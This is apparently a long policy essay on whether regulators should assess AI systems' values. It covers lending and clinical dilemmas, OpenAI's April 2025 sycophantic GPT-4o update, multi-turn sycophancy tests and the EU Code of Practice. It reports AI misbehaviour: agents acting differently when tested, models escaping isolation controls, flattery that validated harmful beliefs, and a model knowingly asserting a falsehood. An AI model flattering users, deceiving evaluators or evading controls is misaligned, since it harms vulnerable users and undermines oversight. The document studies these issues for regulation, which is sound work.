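The developer can then submit the lucky version with a genuine test report, and borrowers are no better off.

However, this trick works just as well on the accuracy and fairness tests that regulators already use. They can counter it by having an outside body test the final version on 100 new conversations, where its chance of passing falls back to 5.8%. Regulators also don't need to measure a system's values as a whole, because they can ask for tests of specific propensities, such as a readiness to misuse customers' money. Researchers at the Bank of Italy have already tested for that one. The results are imperfect, but managers' ratings are also an imperfect measure of good work.

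Boddy and Joseph propose a more ambitious instrument that would measure how rigidly a system holds to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking people, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. Probes like those in Anthropic's filters would read these qualities from the model's internal activity, and developers could turn each one up or down. Regulators could then set lower maximum scores for agents in sensitive industries, and insurers could charge more for agents that scored high.

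This could help with agents that behave well only when tested, since the probes don't rely on what an agent says or does. But Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the method still needs validation. To train and check a probe, researchers need examples in which they already know how persistent or rigid the system is, and they would presumably judge that from its behaviour. If an agent behaved differently in those examples than it does in use, the probe could learn the wrong thing.

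Tests of AI agents can improve once someone defines what to measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026), which Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote with others, proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center. Reliability isn't a value, but the proposal shows that Kapoor and Narayanan, two leading advocates of defences outside the model, also see a need for better tests of the agent itself.

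If a value assessment can't be trusted because the agent recognises it, neither can a performance test that the agent recognises. In that case, the lack of a reliable way to assess values is a poor reason to approve the agent on its performance. Cohen and his co-authors instead argue, according to CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and that the resources needed to build them should be tightly controlled.

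Their proposal doesn't require a regulator to measure values. In the interview, Cohen suggests listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape human control and estimating how much computing power it would take to train one. He accepts that rules based on these estimates would also stop some harmless agents. The rules could become less strict as researchers learned to distinguish agents that would take an opportunity to escape from those that wouldn't. Better value assessments would therefore still help, because regulators could allow more useful agents.

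### Who would approve the values?

People disagree about debt, religion, sex, punishment and how much risk adults may take with their own money. If a company needed a licence for its assistant's values, officials would be taking sides in these disputes, and millions of people might get advice that favoured the officials' views. The next government would inherit this power and could change the approved values, just as the White House told NIST to change its framework.

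Kapoor and Narayanan's warnings about state control over releases in their 2026 essay support this argument, though they don't discuss certifying values. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions later reversed the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that licences for AI models would permanently expand government power over what people can build and publish.

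This is a convincing case against an official list of correct values, but a weaker one for ignoring values altogether. Assistants have values whether or not regulators examine them, and a few companies determine those values, partly by accident. When a bank deploys an assistant, its customers can't vote on the assistant's values and will seldom know what they are. A regulator could require companies to measure certain tendencies and publish the results without saying which result is best. Choosing which tendencies to measure is also a value judgement, but a legislature could make it in public.

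Some dispositions are much less divisive than others. People who disagree about debt can still agree that an assistant shouldn't lie about a loan's interest rate. British regulators already check whether senior bankers are honest, without needing to agree with their politics.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey human laws. Legislatures and courts would supply the standard, so a regulator wouldn't need a moral theory of its own. Liability would also matter less, because such agents would be less likely to cause unlawful harm. But to check whether an agent was disposed to obey the law, someone would have to test it in situations where breaking the law would help it complete its task, and that test would be an assessment of its values.

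A duty to follow the law is more useful as a minimum than as a full description of how an agent should behave. An assistant could nudge people towards larger loans without breaking any rule, and an agent that works in several countries may face conflicting laws. Some governments also pass oppressive laws, which a perfectly obedient agent would help enforce.

### When values can safely be ignored

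A regulator can ignore a system's values if any tendency that matters would either show up as an error in testing or cause damage that somebody could repair afterwards. For this to be true, the system should have a narrow task, an agreed standard of correctness, representative tests and controls it can't affect, and its errors should be reversible.

A system with a narrow task has few ways to act on its dispositions. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", whatever the model is "thinking". But limiting a system's outputs doesn't by itself prevent harm, since a system that can only accept or reject job applicants can still discriminate.

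Testers can recognise a harmful tendency as a mistake when there is an agreed standard of correctness. A bank's validator, for example, can find that a loan formula underestimates how likely one group is to repay, but there was no such standard for the CV tool.

The tests also have to represent real use. The right cases are enough to test a formula, but realistic cases don't help much if an agent can still tell it is being tested.

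Errors should be reversible, or at least their total harm should be small enough to tolerate before someone corrects them. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day, 0.1% of them harmful, makes about 300 harmful decisions in a month. That may be tolerable if the harm is a late refund, but not if it is an eviction. A missed sepsis case can be fatal, but doctors still examine patients who trigger no alert, so they may catch a case the system missed.

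Lastly, the system must not be able to weaken the controls around it. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose steering committee includes two of Cohen's co-authors, has separate principles for validated deployment, assurance while a system runs, the ability to interrupt it, and human oversight. All of these are less effective if an agent can disable a switch or delete a log. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Contraptions' *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* notes that some security sceptics see this as an ordinary failure caused by exposed credentials and excessive privileges. Even if they are right and better engineering could have prevented it, the controls did not meet this condition.

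The systems discussed so far meet the conditions to very different degrees.

| System | Narrow task | Agreed standard | Representative tests | Reversible errors | Controls out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan formula | Yes | Yes, repayment | Mostly, but not for refused applicants | Mostly, if staff review refusals | Yes |
| Sepsis alert | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if each hospital tests it on its own patients | Partly, since staff still examine patients | Yes |
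| CV tool | Yes | No | Possible for the range of applicants | Rarely, since rejected applicants seldom learn of an error | Yes |
| Loan assistant | No | Only for facts such as fees | Uncertain | Sometimes, if anyone notices | Usually |
| Agent that moves money | No | Only for some tasks | Uncertain | Often not | Only with strict permissions |

The bank's regulator can reasonably rely on performance and controls for the loan formula. The CV tool and the loan assistant also need propensity tests, and someone other than the CV tool's provider should decide which preferences are acceptable. A bank could start by capping each payment the money-moving agent makes and delaying large ones so that staff can cancel them. It would have more reason to ask about the agent's dispositions each time it wanted to raise the cap.

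## Clinical advice that has no single right answer

Researchers can check a sepsis alert against laboratory results, but they have no comparable check for many other clinical decisions, because competent doctors who agree on the facts still disagree about what to do.

Suppose a family doctor has one free half-hour tomorrow and two patients who want it. One is 58, with osteoporosis and high cholesterol, and the other is 72, with poorly controlled diabetes. The doctor might pick whoever seems more urgent, whoever has more years of life to gain, or whoever is more likely to need an expensive hospital stay. Isaac Kohane, who heads biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, uses this example to show that even routine scheduling reflects a doctor's values.

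Doctors also disagree about what to do when a patient refuses treatment. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary of a 2026 article in the journal NEJM AI, describes a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia. She refuses supplements and isn't eating more, but her weight is stable. Asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 47% of clinicians put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing imminent harm first. Fourteen language models gave answers ranging from forced feeding to watchful waiting.

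### Accuracy without a right answer

To calculate a model's sensitivity, testers must know which patients are true cases. For the feeding-tube decision, those would be the patients whom doctors ought to feed against their will, and no test identifies them. Specificity is undefined for the same reason, since it depends on knowing which patients doctors ought not to force-feed.

If researchers treated the majority view as correct, they would count 47% of the clinicians as wrong. Suppose 100 cases each split doctors 60 to 40. A model that always gives the majority answer scores 100%, while the average doctor scores 60%. The model's score measures only how well it predicts this panel's votes, and a different panel might have voted the other way.

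Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used his own judgement as the standard. He took 200 pairs of simulated patients, decided which patient in each pair to see first, and put the same pairs to three models, three times each. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

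A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce.

| Agreement with Kohane (κ) | GPT-4o | Gemini Advanced | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Pairs marked easy | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Pairs marked hard | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| All pairs, after the model saw 100 of his other decisions | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.23 means Gemini and Kohane chose the same patient about 62% of the time. The low figures for easy pairs probably reflect a real weakness. The low figures for hard pairs are weak evidence about quality, because no second doctor judged the pairs and another doctor might have disagreed with Kohane just as often.

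He also showed how much such a score depends on the standard. In a separate test of 20 pairs, Claude agreed with him every time. He then changed his own rule so that anyone with eye pain came first, and Claude's kappa fell from 1 to 0.31. These models are long out of date, so their scores are of historical interest, but a newer model's score would still depend on the standard.

### Three letters about one boy

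*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), a review in the New England Journal of Medicine, describes a 14-year-old boy who has always been shorter than about 90% of boys his age. His growth hormone peaked at 8 nanograms per millilitre in a stimulation test, which is low in the United States, where the normal level is above 10, but normal in many other countries, where it is above 7. He has no known cause of short stature, and his bone development is not delayed. Two years of daily hormone injections might add a couple of centimetres to his height, or nothing.

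Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 respond to this case in three roles. As a hormone specialist, it wrote to the boy's insurer asking for treatment and argued that his bone age left little time to act. As the insurer's representative, it denied the request and said the same bone age suggested he was growing normally. Both letters appealed to medical guidelines. As the boy's parents, it told him that treatment could bring unnecessary risks.

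The specialist's instructions were to request approval, and the parents' were to discourage the boy. Only the insurer's instructions left the conclusion open. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that GPT-4 recommended treatment when it took the specialist's perspective, but that recommendation followed its instructions. The experiment shows how readily GPT-4, a model from 2023, would argue for whichever side it was assigned, but gives little evidence of what it would have advised without a role. This readiness matters because a hospital or insurer that deploys a model writes its instructions, and patients seldom see them.

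Medical decision analysis, which dates from the 1950s, offers a way to separate the factual part of such a dispute from the rest. It assigns probabilities to the outcomes and utilities to how much somebody values them. In a simplified version of the boy's case, let p be the probability that treatment adds 2 cm, G the value of those 2 cm, and B the burden of the injections, side effects and cost. Treatment is worthwhile if

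p × G > B, or p > B/G

Suppose everyone agrees that p is 50%. If the boy thinks 2 cm would be worth four times the burden, he should accept treatment at any probability above 25%. If his insurer thinks it worth only 1.25 times the burden, it should want at least 80%. They will disagree even though they accept the same evidence, and a more accurate estimate of p will settle the disagreement only if it is below 25% or above 80%.

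Researchers can measure utilities with methods such as the standard gamble. They ask a person to choose between living in poorer health for certain and taking a gamble that brings either normal health or death, then vary the odds until the person has no preference. Someone who is indifferent at a 90% chance of normal health values the poorer state at 0.9. But the method is slow, answers depend on how the question is worded, and a survey average may not fit an individual patient.

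### Fifty dilemmas, 12 models and 25 doctors

The most detailed comparison of models with doctors so far is a test called VALUEPRISM. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, built it around four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). By design, medical ethics does not rank these principles.

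Doctors reviewed 110 cases that a language model had drafted, rejected 60 and edited about half of the rest. Each of the 50 remaining cases offers two medically reasonable options, and choosing either one sacrifices something. In one, holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily would protect the patient but override their autonomy. Twenty-five American doctors answered every case once, and 12 models answered each one ten times.

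The doctors' median level of disagreement corresponds to a split of 18 to 7, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of them. A typical model, by contrast, gave the same answer in at least nine of ten runs on 82% of the cases, and its answers were no more likely to vary where the doctors were divided. In a test of three models, rewording a case changed fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the same question. Reversing the ethically important facts changed 23%. The models' consistency therefore doesn't depend only on particular phrases.

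If 10,000 patients had cases that would split a panel of 25 doctors 18 to 7, and each patient saw one of those doctors at random, about 2,800 would get the minority recommendation. If they all asked the same consistent model instead, almost none would, and asking it again for a second opinion would almost always produce the same recommendation.

When a clinical question has no single right answer, relying on one model is a problem because it gives everyone the same answer, including patients who would have weighed the question differently. Consistency is still usually good, and a patient's treatment ideally should not depend on who is on duty.

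Chandak and colleagues also estimated what each model gives priority to. They labelled each option as promoting, violating or leaving alone each principle, scored these as +1, −1 and 0, and subtracted the second option's scores from the first's. If q is the probability of choosing the first option, then

ln(q/(1 − q)) = w_A·Δ_A + w_B·Δ_B + w_N·Δ_N + w_J·Δ_J

Each Δ is the difference between the two options' scores on one principle, and each w is the weight that best fits the choices across all 50 cases. Suppose one option respects a refusal and risks harm, while the other does the opposite, with Δ_A (autonomy) equal to 2 and Δ_N (avoiding harm) equal to −2. A model with weights of 0.8 for autonomy and 0.4 for avoiding harm would respect the refusal 69% of the time. If its weight for autonomy were 0.2 instead, it would do so 40% of the time.

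The researchers then converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%, and autonomy's share was 43.7% for the doctors as a group. Eight models were within the distance from the group's profile that covered 95% of individual doctors. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%. The models differed from one another about as much as the doctors did, so there is no sign in this test that AI developers have all converged on one set of medical priorities.

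These percentages are less precise than they look. When other doctors relabelled the cases, any two of them agreed on only 59% of the labels. With the new labels, the top priority stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full ranking of principles stayed the same for only two. The order of the models by distance from the doctors changed much less. The finding that GPT 5.2 weighs these cases less like the panel than Gemini 3 Pro does is therefore more reliable than any claim about which principle either model puts first.

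The panel was a convenience sample, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, and no one took part as a patient. Nobody could ask a question, consult a colleague or suggest a compromise, although doctors resolve many real disputes in these ways.

### The Human Values Project

Kohane, who helped write the VALUEPRISM paper, wants much broader evidence. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international effort to record what both lay people and professionals decide in clinical situations and what they think the decision should be. According to Mount Sinai, where Kohane lectured in December 2025, the project measures how models respond to medical dilemmas by default and how far users can change those responses. Harvard Magazine reports that planned settings include rural India and cities in China and the United States.

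When a listener asked Kohane whether ethical codes would have to vary by ZIP code, he replied that developers can and should adjust models to local differences. Local data would improve on 25 American doctors, but a model adjusted to what most people in a district want could still be wrong for a patient there who wants something else.

### Keeping models to settled questions

One way to avoid the problem is to let models answer only questions on which doctors agree. Testers can then count errors as usual. *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer assistant, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. A regulator can object to those errors without taking a position on autonomy or justice.

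The drawback is that patients and doctors would lose the model's help with some of their hardest decisions. Someone would also have to separate the contested questions from the rest, and many contested questions don't look contested. For example, whether a boy has a hormone deficiency can depend on which country's cutoff is used.

The models can't be relied on to identify disputed questions. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose an option, about 99% of replies still recommended one. A model's answers also vary no more on divisive cases than on others, so a filter couldn't use that variation to detect them. A hospital would need a separate control to recognise disputed questions, and would have to build it from records of doctors disagreeing.

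### Leaving the choice to doctor and patient

A model could instead describe the options and recommend none. This fits how doctors are supposed to make such decisions, by discussing them with the patient. But the discussion takes up more of a short appointment, and some patients are too ill to take part. Describing the options without recommending one also doesn't suit an insurer's system that has to approve or refuse a treatment. Kohane told Harvard Magazine that a 3% drop in approvals across a whole system could redirect billions of dollars.

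A list of options isn't neutral either, because the model still selects what to include, what to put first and how vividly to describe a side effect. In VALUEPRISM, the models' explanations covered about 86% of the relevant principles on the two sides, but may have given more space to the side the model chose. Dropping the final recommendation might not remove any such slant.

Telling the model what the patient wants should help, but it doesn't determine how much weight the model gives those wishes. The VALUEPRISM cases included the wishes of the patient or the patient's representative, and the models still differed widely on autonomy. Models also don't always adapt as intended. After seeing 100 of Kohane's decisions, two of his three models agreed with him less than before.

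A hospital could also show doctors the answers of several models with different priorities. Chandak and colleagues consider this but point out that it multiplies the computing required, and that choosing which models to include is another value judgement.

### Publishing a profile of the model's choices

According to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, Kohane led the group effort behind the NEJM AI article. The article proposes a "Values In the Model" label for clinical AI. Testers would run each tool on a large library of dilemmas and publish how it tends to decide, for example whether it favours aggressive treatment or puts autonomy ahead of preventing harm. The label would compare the tool's choices with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and others. Developers would also disclose whether they had deliberately trained the tool towards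 a viewpoint, such as that of a hospital paid for each procedure.

This assesses a model's values from its behaviour alone. Testers need the model's answers but not its weights or training data, and they don't have to decide which answers are right. A behaviour-based regime could therefore require such a label alongside the usual performance tests.

Basu (2026) noted in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* that no data yet existed to fill in these labels. VALUEPRISM now supplies some and gives an idea of the work involved. Each doctor on the panel worked unpaid for about an hour, and a library that also represents patients and insurers would need many more people. Testers would have to replace the cases regularly, because published benchmarks tend to end up in training data and a developer could train a model to produce an attractive profile. They would also have to repeat the test after each update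 and, as the growth-hormone letters suggest, with the hospital's or insurer's actual instructions.

A label that reports only "autonomy: 12%" would depend on uncertain judgements about how to classify each option. Publishing the model's choices would be more useful. For the feeding-tube case, the label could state how often the model recommended the tube in ten runs, next to the clinicians' split of 47% to 53%. A hospital's ethics committee could understand that without knowing statistics and decide whether it wanted the same answer for every such patient.

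## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, without having measured how often the model flattered users. The new version praised and agreed with users so readily that the company withdrew it within days.

Most of what outsiders know about the release comes from two accounts by OpenAI. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the end of April, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May, describes the training and the release decision in much more detail.

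### A reward for pleasing users

During training, OpenAI has the model write replies, scores them on several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

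Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. The signal based on user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total weight that goes to user ratings, the combined scores are

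candid = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one once w exceeds one third. At a weight of 0.2, training still favours the candid reply, by 0.74 to 0.66, but at 0.4 it favours the flattering one, by 0.72 to 0.68. A thumbs-up stands in for having helped someone, much as the managers' ratings in the CV tool stood in for good work.

### Four checks before release

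OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not stop the release |
| Expert testing | How the model seemed to experienced staff who talked to it | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
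| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. But no release test measured it. The expert testers didn't name it as a problem either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their vague doubts against good numbers and chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

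The people who rated the model were the ones it was flattering. They would probably have rated it well whether it had become more helpful or just more agreeable. OpenAI therefore couldn't tell from the A/B test which had happened, though it is understandable that a company would trust the numbers over a feeling.

### Withdrawal within five days

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

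According to OpenAI, the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

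That reply was recognisably harmful on its own. Much of the other flattery would have been harder to object to, because it is sometimes right to tell someone that their plan is brave. The problem was how often the model said such things, which a filter that checks replies one at a time misses.

Suppose the old version endorsed doubtful plans in 40% of conversations and the new one in 60%. A single endorsement would be only 1.5 times as likely to come from the new version as from the old. But with 200 conversations from each, the 20-percentage-point gap would be about four times its standard error, and so very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's A/B test, which compared the two versions in real use, could have revealed the problem if someone had counted unwarranted agreement as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

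### Did the checks fail?

The case shows that a disposition can pass every check a company makes on a system's outputs. Such checks can still detect dispositions if they are designed to look for them. By August 2025 OpenAI had a test for sycophancy that scores a model's replies to conversations resembling real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for its reasoning version, where lower scores mean less sycophancy. OpenAI could have run a similar test in April if it had treated sycophancy as a risk that could stop a release.

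A defender of behaviour-based rules could also say that the system worked, because users complained and OpenAI withdrew the update, explained what had gone wrong and added a test. Willison (2025), who had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin, compared its second to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug". The next model, GPT-5, also seems to have been less sycophantic in real use. In OpenAI's early trials, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

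This defence is fair, but it relies on users noticing the fault. They noticed this one because it was sudden and crude. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that ChatGPT had already been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while, and that the update made this much worse. The GPT-4o version that scored 0.145 was the most recent one in August, months after OpenAI withdrew the update. Restoring the old model reversed the sudden increase but didn't fix the problem that existed before it.

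A gradual increase would be even harder to notice. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each had raised the share of unwarranted endorsements by 4 percentage points, the total increase would have been the same 20 points as in the example, but the change might never have been obvious to users at any one time.

OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive* warns that targeting the visible behaviour may teach a model to flatter in ways users don't recognise, though it accepts that subtler flattery was an improvement in the short term. The fall in flattery in real use is better evidence than the test scores, since a model can learn to do well on tests that resemble its training reward, but OpenAI measured both itself.

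The defence also depends on the harm being reversible. OpenAI could restore a model in a day, but it couldn't undo what people had done on the model's advice. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) reports the case of Michael Lines, a man with bipolar disorder who says that conversations with GPT-4o in 2025 turned a manic episode into a delusion lasting weeks and pushed him to attempt suicide. According to his complaint, ChatGPT validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ. No court has yet tested these claims, and the report doesn't establish whether he was using the April version. But user feedback is least reliable for the people sycophancy can harm most, because someone in the state he describes is unlikely to report agreement as a fault and may well give it a thumbs-up.

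### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Newer models still give in to users, especially in long conversations. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models against a simulated user, played by a language model, who is confidently wrong and argues for up to 25 turns. The test used 100 questions with a false factual assumption and 100 that rest on a stereotype. A model failed if it asserted the false claim or the stereotype as generally true.

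| Model | False claim, within 5 turns | False claim, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

A five-turn test would have missed more than half of GPT-5.6 Terra's failures on facts. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better because developers train them not to endorse stereotypes, but don't similarly train them to hold on to a fact when someone keeps disputing it.

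The models rarely failed because they didn't know the answer. The four models failed to give the correct answer at the start in only 2% to 8% of the factual cases. In one conversation, DeepSeek correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal, then agreed on the twelfth turn that the lights weigh the cars. In its written reasoning, it described this agreement as a lie. Among the factual failures for which the researchers had such reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct answer in 83% of DeepSeek's and Gemini's cases and in half of Claude's. These models would have been marked correct on an accuracy test that posed each question only once.

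The percentages aren't estimates of how often ordinary users get a false answer, since few people argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own, although a human checker agreed with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts.

Sycophancy can also depend on how people reach a model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared four models in their public chat interfaces and through the API, the connection software developers use. They took personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. For 1,000 posts where the forum had blamed the poster, they checked whether a model validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's framing. They also described another 1,000 conflicts from each party's side, and counted a model as sycophantic if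 it told both parties that they weren't at fault.

| Model | Sycophantic responses, chat interface | Sycophantic responses, API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

These totals combine the four measures and probably overstate the problem, because softening criticism can be ordinary politeness. Siding with both parties is harder to excuse. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but in only 43% through its chat interface. The study can't determine what causes such gaps, though chat products often have extra instructions and safeguards. Regulators should therefore test the product that people use. A review cited by Klem and Peters found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies had mainly used the API.

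A lower sycophancy score isn't always better either. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Sycophancy is therefore a propensity with a suitable range, like the appetite for risk in the earlier example of the three bets. A release test that penalised only agreement would reward needlessly harsh models.

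### Release criteria and lawsuits

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was testers' impressions and A/B results looked good. Under this policy, the doubts about the April update would have formally counted in the launch decision. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to announce even subtle updates.

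OpenAI's later tests cover some related behaviour. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests with simulated users, which can follow a model's conduct over a whole conversation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for OpenAI's newest flagship, describes alignment evaluations that the model had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI adopted those evaluations in response to a different kind of failure, its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI sets the criteria for all of these tests and decides whether a model has met them.

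Courts may impose others. By June 2026 OpenAI faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated California proceeding, and Florida had become the first state to sue it, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Eight states sued in October over how ChatGPT earns users' trust, responds to vulnerable people and protects children (Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*). Most of these cases concern ChatGPT's behaviour over many months, so the five days in April are a small part of the dispute.

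One plaintiff wants a court to regulate ChatGPT's tendency to reinforce delusions. She says GPT-4o reinforced her former partner's delusions for months and helped him harass her. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* reports that her claims include negligence and defective design, and that she is asking for an order requiring safeguards against this tendency. She also alleges that after OpenAI had flagged the man as a threat, a member of its safety staff reviewed his account and restored it. If she wins the order, someone will have to measure how often the model goes along with a delusion over long conversations to check that OpenAI has complied.

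## Tests of a model's tendencies under the EU Code of Practice

OpenAI released its flattering update about three months before the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. These rules are separate from those for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, which are classified by what people use them for. The strictest duties for general-purpose models depend on how capable a model is, whatever anyone builds on it. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that lawmakers added the rules for these models late in the negotiations over the EU AI Act. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply, which includes considering what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

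### Ten propensities

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

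Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to identify the large-scale risks of each model before release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must always assess four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. They must also look for other large-scale risks and consider what could cause them. The possible causes include ten propensities:

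- misalignment with human intent
- misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
- a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for instance to manipulate or deceive
- a tendency to "hallucinate", spread misinformation or obscure sources
- discriminatory bias
- unreliable performance
- "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard for legal duties and other people's protected interests
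- pursuing goals, harmfully resisting changes to them, or seeking power
- colluding with other AI systems
- failing to coordinate with other AI systems, or coming into conflict with them.

Ordinary performance tests could detect some of these tendencies, such as bias and unreliability. Others, such as lawlessness and resistance to goal changes, concern what a model favours, so testing for them would mean assessing the model's values. The Code doesn't specify whose values count as human values.

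A provider has to consider the ten propensities as possible sources of risk but doesn't have to measure each one. It has less choice when assessing the four compulsory risks. One of these is loss of control, and the Code lists misalignment, deception, resistance to goal changes and power-seeking among its possible causes, so a provider could hardly assess that risk without testing some of the model's dispositions.

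Milder tendencies are easier to leave out. Flattery isn't on the list, although the Code mentions public mental health among the risks providers should consider. A systemic risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market. A provider could reasonably conclude that a tendency to suggest slightly larger loans doesn't qualify as a systemic risk, even if many banks used its model.

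### The evidence a provider needs

For each risk, the provider develops scenarios of how the harm might happen, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. The provider sets its own criteria for that decision, as under the high-risk rules, but must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It also reports the results to the AI Office and keeps the documentation for at least ten years.

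The Code is much more specific about testing than the Act's high-risk rules. Tests must be reproducible and free of methodological flaws, and their results must be a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A provider can demonstrate this last quality, which researchers call external validity, by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. Testers must also use up-to-date techniques to bring out the model's propensities and to reduce the risk that the model deceives them. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming on it.

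Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks. Where appropriate, testers should have access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, relevant training data and a version with as few safeguards as possible. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one that has already passed or the provider has searched and found nobody qualified.

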